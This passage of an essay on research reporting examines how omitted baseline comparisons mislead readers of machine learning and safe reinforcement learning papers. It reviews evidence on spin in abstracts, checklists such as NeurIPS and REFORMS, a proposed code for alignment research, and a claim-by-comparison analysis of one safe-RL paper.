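| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Are you interested in the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 |

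The first three differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. The effect on perceived benefit is modest and uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35 points.

The second row is the most relevant to omitted comparisons. Clinicians who read the slanted version seem to have noticed that something was wrong, because they thought the study was less rigorous. They still rated the treatment as more beneficial than the other group did, so noticing a fault didn't make them discount the conclusion enough.

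The trial doesn't isolate the effect of omission, because the researchers tested several kinds of spin together, including incomplete reporting of the main result, an emphasis on favourable secondary results and optimistic wording. The clinicians also read only an abstract, as many readers of machine learning papers do, whereas a reviewer would have had the full article. There is little other evidence of this kind, even in medicine. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, found that only two of the 35 reports it covered had examined how spin affects readers.

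### Readers of machine learning papers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers of machine learning papers allow for a missing baseline. There is some related evidence on whether experts can guess the missing result from their knowledge of the field. If they can, an omission matters less to them.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave 25 language technology researchers descriptions of two methods and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Individual answers matched the majority about 75% of the time, so the researchers largely shared the same wrong intuitions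 rather than guessing at random.

Forty-five pairs are too few to rule out modest skill, and Wen and colleagues describe the set as challenging. Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact raised the score to 60%. Still, the result suggests that a reader who starts at 50%, as in the worked example, isn't being too pessimistic about their own expertise.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons. It got 64.4% of the same pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. A tool like this might one day help readers roughly predict the result of a comparison that a paper left out. But both its training data and the answers used to grade it came from tables in published papers. If authors tend to choose baselines they can beat, the model will have learned to predict which method wins in published comparisons, and that isn't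 always the better method.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. *LLM or Human?* (2026) recruited people who had recently written or reviewed machine learning papers, along with employees of a large technology company, and had them judge abstracts from a pool of 150 papers. It varied whether a person or a language model had written the abstract. Researchers could give similar readers three versions of the same paper: one that reports the strong baseline, one that omits it without comment, and one that omits it and explains why. They could ask each reader how likely the new method is to beat that baseline. If the explanation didn't change the answers, it would be hard to argue that explaining an omission keeps readers from being misled.

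## Whether reporting rules let readers judge the claims

A middle position between the defenders of explained omissions and their critics is that authors may leave out a comparison if they state which of their claims depend on it. For instance, authors who did not compare their method with a Lagrangian method could still claim that theirs keeps to the cost limit, but they would have to drop the claim that it beats existing safe RL methods or mark it as untested. TMLR's criterion is close to this position because it lets authors reduce their claims instead of running more experiments.

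*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, makes a related distinction between scientific studies and demonstrations of impressive systems. It says both are useful but conflating them does harm. A demonstration supports the claim that something can be done, and the problem arises when the paper also claims that its system is the best.

The middle position works only if readers can match each claim to the comparison behind it. That's hard when an abstract makes four claims and the results section has one table. A reporting rule could require authors to show which comparison supports each claim, but most existing rules don't.

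### What existing checklists require

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) includes a completed copy of the 2019 version of the machine learning reproducibility checklist in its appendix. The checklist's 17 items cover mathematics, code, proofs, data, settings, the number of runs, error bars and computers. One item requires researchers to explain any data they excluded, but none concerns baselines, so researchers don't have to explain why they left out a competing method. Yang and colleagues marked the item on excluded data as not applicable because their data came from simulators.

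Yang and colleagues answered "yes" to 15 items and "not applicable" to two, but a "yes" doesn't guarantee that the paper reports the information an item covers. One item covers the range of settings the researchers tried and how they chose among them. Yang and colleagues answered that they had picked five random seeds, and cited a section of the appendix. That section lists the final settings, with one set per task for all the algorithms, but not the range they searched, so readers can't tell whether the competing methods got a fair amount of tuning.

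NeurIPS (2021) took some of the wording of its checklist directly from the reproducibility checklist. Under the first item of the 2026 version, *PaperChecklist*, the claims in the abstract and introduction should reflect the paper's contributions and scope, and should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize". A reviewer could use this item against a paper that claims to beat all safe RL methods after testing two, but the item doesn't require authors to list the methods they left out. NeurIPS (2026) also tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS is more direct about competitions, where it has reviewers check whether each proposal's baselines are "available and credible".

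*REFORMS* (2024) is a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in their research, for example to predict medical outcomes. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues' *REFORMS checklist template* requires authors to justify that they compared their model with appropriate baselines. Under the guidelines, they must show that the baselines were well tuned and the comparison was fair. The guidelines exempt comparisons with people, so the item wouldn't apply to Chen and colleagues' contest between AI agents and safety researchers.

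The guidelines also require authors to describe every model they trained during the study. Authors who ran a competing method that outperformed their own would therefore have to report it, but the rule doesn't cover methods they never tried. Kapoor and colleagues require a reason for excluding samples from the data, but not for excluding methods.

A review of medical papers suggests that authors seldom report exclusions unless asked to. The review, described in an appendix to *REFORMS*, covered 100 publications on quality of life. Of these, 75 stated which patients the researchers had included, but only six of those 75 also stated which they had excluded.

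*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) comes from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to choose and configure algorithms. It advises researchers to include both simple established algorithms and competitive alternatives, and to tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. It adds that a random baseline is often relevant and very simple to run. McFadden and colleagues found that some security papers lacked this comparison.

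One set of rules, written for AI agents that design experiments, does require a reason for each exclusion. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) instructs the agent to mark every candidate baseline as selected or excluded "with a rationale". Each baseline must also have an official implementation or clear community code, so an agent could exclude a strong method because nobody had released its code, and truthfully give that as its reason. The rules apply to the agent's planning, so readers benefit only if the reasons also appear in the paper.

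| Rules | What authors must do about baselines | Reason required for leaving a method out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility checklist, 2019 | Nothing | No, only for excluded data |
| NeurIPS checklist, item on claims | Match claims to results | No |
| *REFORMS* | Justify that baselines are appropriate and well tuned | No, only for excluded data |
| Navaie's code for alignment research | Use baselines that fit the claims | No, only for withheld material |
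| Instructions for AI agents | Select or exclude every candidate | Yes |

### A code written for alignment research

The fourth row of the table refers to a code that Navaie (2026) proposes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that the usual standards of machine learning are too weak for safety claims. Most of the field would consider a model excellent if it behaved well in 99.9% of tests, but a safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%. The code has eight principles, and a reviewer scores a paper on each one, giving 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if the paper meets the standard. When in doubt, the reviewer gives the lower score.

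The third principle bears most directly on omitted comparisons. To score 2, a paper needs "clear metrics and baselines aligned to claims", enough experimental detail, and at least one robustness check proportionate to the claim. A paper with unclear baselines scores 1. The principle is close to the middle position, since the baselines a paper needs depend on its claims. But it doesn't require authors to name the methods they left out, so a reviewer who doesn't know the field may not notice that the baselines don't fit the claims.

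It would also help to require authors to report failures and null results, including comparisons they ran and lost, and to publish their plans before the experiment. In the earlier example of four equally good rivals, authors who must name their two rivals in advance come first in one experiment out of three, instead of three out of five. That is still more often than they would against all four, but readers can see that the table has only two rivals.

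Part of the code covers material that authors can't publish, such as dangerous prompts or a company's model weights. Navaie sets out four levels of disclosure. At the first, everything is public. At the second, authors remove the sensitive details, and at the third they show them only to vetted outsiders. At the fourth, they publish later, once the risk has fallen. Authors who withhold material must list it, justify the decision, describe how others can get access and say when they will reconsider. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer signs each decision, and outsiders can appeal.

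The third level could let vetted researchers run some comparisons that only a company can run today, such as testing a competing training method on an unreleased model. The list of what authors must state would also suit an omitted comparison fairly well. They would name the missing method, explain why it is missing, describe what someone else would need to run the comparison, and say what would make them run it themselves. Navaie doesn't extend the rule this far.

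Navaie contrasts the code with STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. STREAM belongs to a group of frameworks that apply to whole organisations, release decisions or model reports. The code applies earlier, when researchers first make a claim in a paper.

### The audit and the pilot

To test whether people could use the scoring system, Navaie applied it to eight influential papers. They include the one that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The table gives the average scores for four of the eight principles.

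| Area | Papers | Full reporting | Claims fit the evidence | Independent verification | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Red-teaming and safety evaluation | 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Robustness | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, which doesn't fit these numbers. This is probably because a paper gets a 1 for strong checks by its own authors, so a group can average 1.00 even if no outsider verified anything.

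The column on claims and evidence, which includes the criterion about baselines, averages exactly 1 in all four groups. It is the highest-scoring of the four principles, but the score hardly helps a reader tell which papers have adequate comparisons. A three-point scale may be too coarse for that.

A second person independently scored three of the eight papers. The two scorers agreed on 83% of the 24 scores, and weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. That would be a good result in a larger sample. But only three of the 24 scores concerned the principle about claims and baselines, so the audit can't establish that reviewers agree on it. The poor agreement about baselines among Király and colleagues' readers is some reason to doubt that they would. Navaie presents the audit only as a sign that the scoring is feasible.

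Navaie is also measuring how common five practices are in alignment papers, and plans to use at least 30 papers and two coders. So far Navaie has published a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone.

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
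| Discusses limitations or remaining risk in substance | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

The intervals are wide because the sample is so small. For a practice that appears in none of n papers, the upper end of this kind of interval is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

which is 28% for ten papers. Independent verification could therefore be absent from the field or present in a quarter of its papers. The figure also depends on timing. A paper usually comes out before anyone else has had a chance to repeat the work, so it can't cite a replication of itself. It could cite an outside audit or an external red team (people who try to make the system fail), but none of the ten did.

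Nine papers in ten discussed their limitations, which supports the defenders of explained omissions, but Navaie counted any discussion that went beyond boilerplate and did not record whether it covered missing comparisons. For example, the paper by Yang and colleagues has a thoughtful paragraph on limitations in its conclusion, but that paragraph discusses a setting that may not grow large enough for the method to find the best policy and doesn't mention the competing methods they never ran.

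### A claim-by-comparison table

The same paper is a useful test of the middle position because it makes several kinds of claim and explains some of its omissions. Yang and colleagues introduced a method called SPACE, which learns from an existing controller that may be unsafe or bad at the task. They call this controller a "baseline policy", meaning a policy to learn from rather than a competing method. Each round of training has three steps. SPACE first changes its policy to increase reward, as TRPO does. It then moves the policy back to within a certain distance of the controller, and finally to the nearest policy predicted to meet the cost limit. The permitted distance from the controller grows whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen.

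The abstract claims that SPACE "consistently outperforms several state-of-the-art baselines" on five tasks, with 40% more reward and ten times fewer constraint violations on average. All five baselines come from one family. One is PCPO, a relative of CPO that also moves the policy back to the safe set after each update. The other four are versions of CPO and PCPO that get extra reward for staying close to the teacher, with a weight that is fixed or meant to fade during training.

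The table below breaks the paper down by claim.

| Claim | Comparison needed | Run? | Reason if not | How to check | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE converges in a finite number of steps | None | – | The claim is a theorem | Read the proof and its assumptions | The theorem, for a simplified problem |
| SPACE can learn safely from a bad teacher | Several different teachers | Yes | – | Look at the cost for each teacher | The claim, for the teachers and tasks tested |
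| Adjusting the distance to the teacher helps | SPACE with a fixed distance | Yes | – | Look at each task separately | The claim on some tasks; no gain in reward on one |
| SPACE uses a teacher better than simpler methods do | Fading weight; imitation followed by ordinary training | Yes, partly in the appendix | – | Compare the appendix with the abstract | The claim on the traffic and car-racing tasks |
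| SPACE beats state-of-the-art safe RL methods | A tuned Lagrangian method | No | None given | See whether the tasks have a cost signal and a limit | An advantage over the CPO family on some tasks |
| The same claim | A method that plans with a model | No | "Hard to compare", since SPACE uses no model | See whether a model was available | A claim about methods without a model |

The first row's claim is a guarantee, so leaving out a competing method cannot affect it. Its weak point is an assumption about the size of the sets of permitted policies. Yang and colleagues call this assumption too strong in the appendix.

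On the fourth row, the appendix contradicts the introduction. Yang and colleagues write in the introduction that SPACE outperforms state-of-the-art safe RL algorithms "in all cases", but they report in the appendix that the two methods with a fading weight did about as well as SPACE, or slightly better, on the tasks with simulated point and ant robots. In the main results section, they compare SPACE with these two methods only on the traffic and car-racing tasks, explaining that those tasks are more challenging.

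There is also something wrong with the description of the fading weight. The paper gives the rule as

λ(k+1) = λ(k)^β, with β between 0 and 1

and sets the weight to 1. But 1 raised to any power is 1, so a weight that starts there never fades. Since the fading and fixed versions gave different results, the researchers probably ran something other than what they printed. No item on the reproducibility checklist caught this, though anyone who tried to rebuild the baseline would notice.

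The main text also gives a reason for not copying the teacher and training the copy further, which is that in many applications nobody has access to the teacher's network. But the comparison was still possible, and in the appendix the researchers trained a new network to imitate the teacher and then trained it further. This network matched SPACE's reward on the car-racing task, though more slowly and with more violations, and did worse than SPACE on most of the other tasks.

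The missing Lagrangian method is the most serious gap. Yang and colleagues cite several such methods, including PID control, and say only that they use projections instead. All their tasks have a cost signal and a limit, and Achiam and colleagues had run a Lagrangian method on the same kinds of robot task in 2017. It could even have used the teacher, by maximising

J_R(π) − w·J_D(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

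where J_D is the distance from the teacher and w its weight. By the time the paper came out, Ray and colleagues had also reported that Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limit better than CPO.

The paper gives the time per update, so readers can check whether computing time would have justified leaving out the Lagrangian method. On a road-grid traffic task, SPACE took 91.4 seconds per update for 200 updates, so five runs of an equally fast method would take about 25 hours. On the car-racing task, at 971.6 seconds per update for 600 updates, five runs would take about 34 days on one machine. The researchers could reasonably have left the Lagrangian method out of the car-racing experiment for this reason, but hardly out of the traffic one.

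The omission of the model-based method is harder to judge. That method needs a safe teacher, while SPACE is designed for teachers that may be unsafe. But one of the teachers in the experiments incurred almost no safety cost, and every task ran in a simulator, so a partial comparison may have been possible. Leaving the method out is fine if the claim covers only methods that work without a model.

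Under the middle position, Yang and colleagues could have published the same experiments with a different sentence in the abstract. It might say that SPACE was the only one of six related methods to keep to the cost limit on all three traffic and car-racing tasks, and that they had not tested Lagrangian methods. This claim is weaker but still useful, and their evidence supports it.

The wording of the abstract matters more than a claim-by-comparison table in an appendix. In the trial by Boutron and colleagues, spin in an abstract swayed even doctors, so the table would probably do little for readers who have already absorbed "state-of-the-art" from the abstract.

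### Boilerplate and gaming

Authors could fill in such a table with stock phrases. Surveys listed in the appendix to *REFORMS* suggest that authors tend to report the easy items and skip the informative ones. Of 152 medical papers that used machine learning to predict a diagnosis or outcome, 98% described where the data came from, as the guidelines for such papers require, but only 29% explained how they handled missing data. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language technology conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but 10% or fewer gave details of the search for them. Readers need those details to judge whether a baseline had a fair chance.

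A good rule would therefore require a reason that somebody can check. A reviewer can compare "34 days on our only machine" with the experiments the authors did run, whereas "computationally infeasible" is boilerplate. As the earlier probability example showed, a reason that readers can't check shouldn't change their estimate.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Authors write the list of claims and comparisons themselves, so they can leave out the row that would embarrass them. Navaie proposes seven safeguards, including random audits of published code and data, a lottery that selects important claims for independent testing, and a public channel for reporting errors. Random audits deter cheating only if

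p · L > G

where p is the chance of an audit, L what the author loses if caught and G what the author gains by cheating. With one paper in 20 audited, the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain. Navaie accepts that well-funded groups may still produce convincing but empty paperwork.

These safeguards are also better at catching false statements than omissions. An auditor can check that the code exists and produces the published numbers, but has to know the field to decide that a Lagrangian method belonged in the table. A simple remedy is to let reviewers add rows that the authors then have to fill in.

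It would help if authors drafted the table before running any experiments. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises students to survey the literature before they start work, because otherwise they may be left "scrambling to explain" why they didn't build on existing research. Readers have most reason to distrust explanations written that late.

### The cost to small groups

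Strict rules about baselines could shut out researchers with little computing power. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that rigorous performance comparisons in reinforcement learning often require a prohibitive amount of computation. They blame this for some of the field's misleading claims and recommend that researchers also use other kinds of experiment.

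Navaie's code would add to the expense, because it requires an independent check of any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure. Navaie acknowledges that this could favour rich laboratories, and suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for such checks and that outsiders who repeat experiments get free computing time. Exploratory work would face much lighter requirements.

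The claim-by-comparison table avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require new experiments. A small group can write "no" in the third column and narrow the claim to fit. The main drawback is that a group that admits it hasn't tested the strongest competitor may look worse than one that says nothing. Navaie describes the same difficulty for laboratories that adopt the code when others don't, and proposes that conferences require the code of everyone so that candour no longer puts any group at a disadvantage.

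### Whether checklists have changed behaviour

The measured effects of reporting rules come from other fields and concern data, not baselines. In 1999, reviewers could tell that data were missing in 16% of 989 studies in education journals. They thought the true share was much higher, because authors so rarely mentioned missing data. A task force of the American Psychological Association then recommended better reporting, and in 2003 reviewers could detect missing data in 42% of 545 studies. In its appendix, *REFORMS* attributes the increase to the recommendation. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and reporting habits may have been changing anyway. Even if the recommendation caused the whole increase, many authors probably still didn't report their missing data.

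Promises to provide information later have a worse record. When researchers requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had pledged to share it on request, they received none for 1,669 (93%). An offer to run a missing comparison later is the same kind of pledge. Editors can check what a paper says before publication, but a pledge is tested only when someone asks the authors to keep it. This is a reason to prefer rules that require authors to include the information in the paper.

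Nobody has yet tested Navaie's code in this way. Navaie plans first to compare papers that follow similar practices with papers that don't. A conference, funder or laboratory would then adopt the code for one group of projects, while a control group followed the existing rules. Until then, Navaie asks readers to treat the code as a well-specified proposal and not as something that works.
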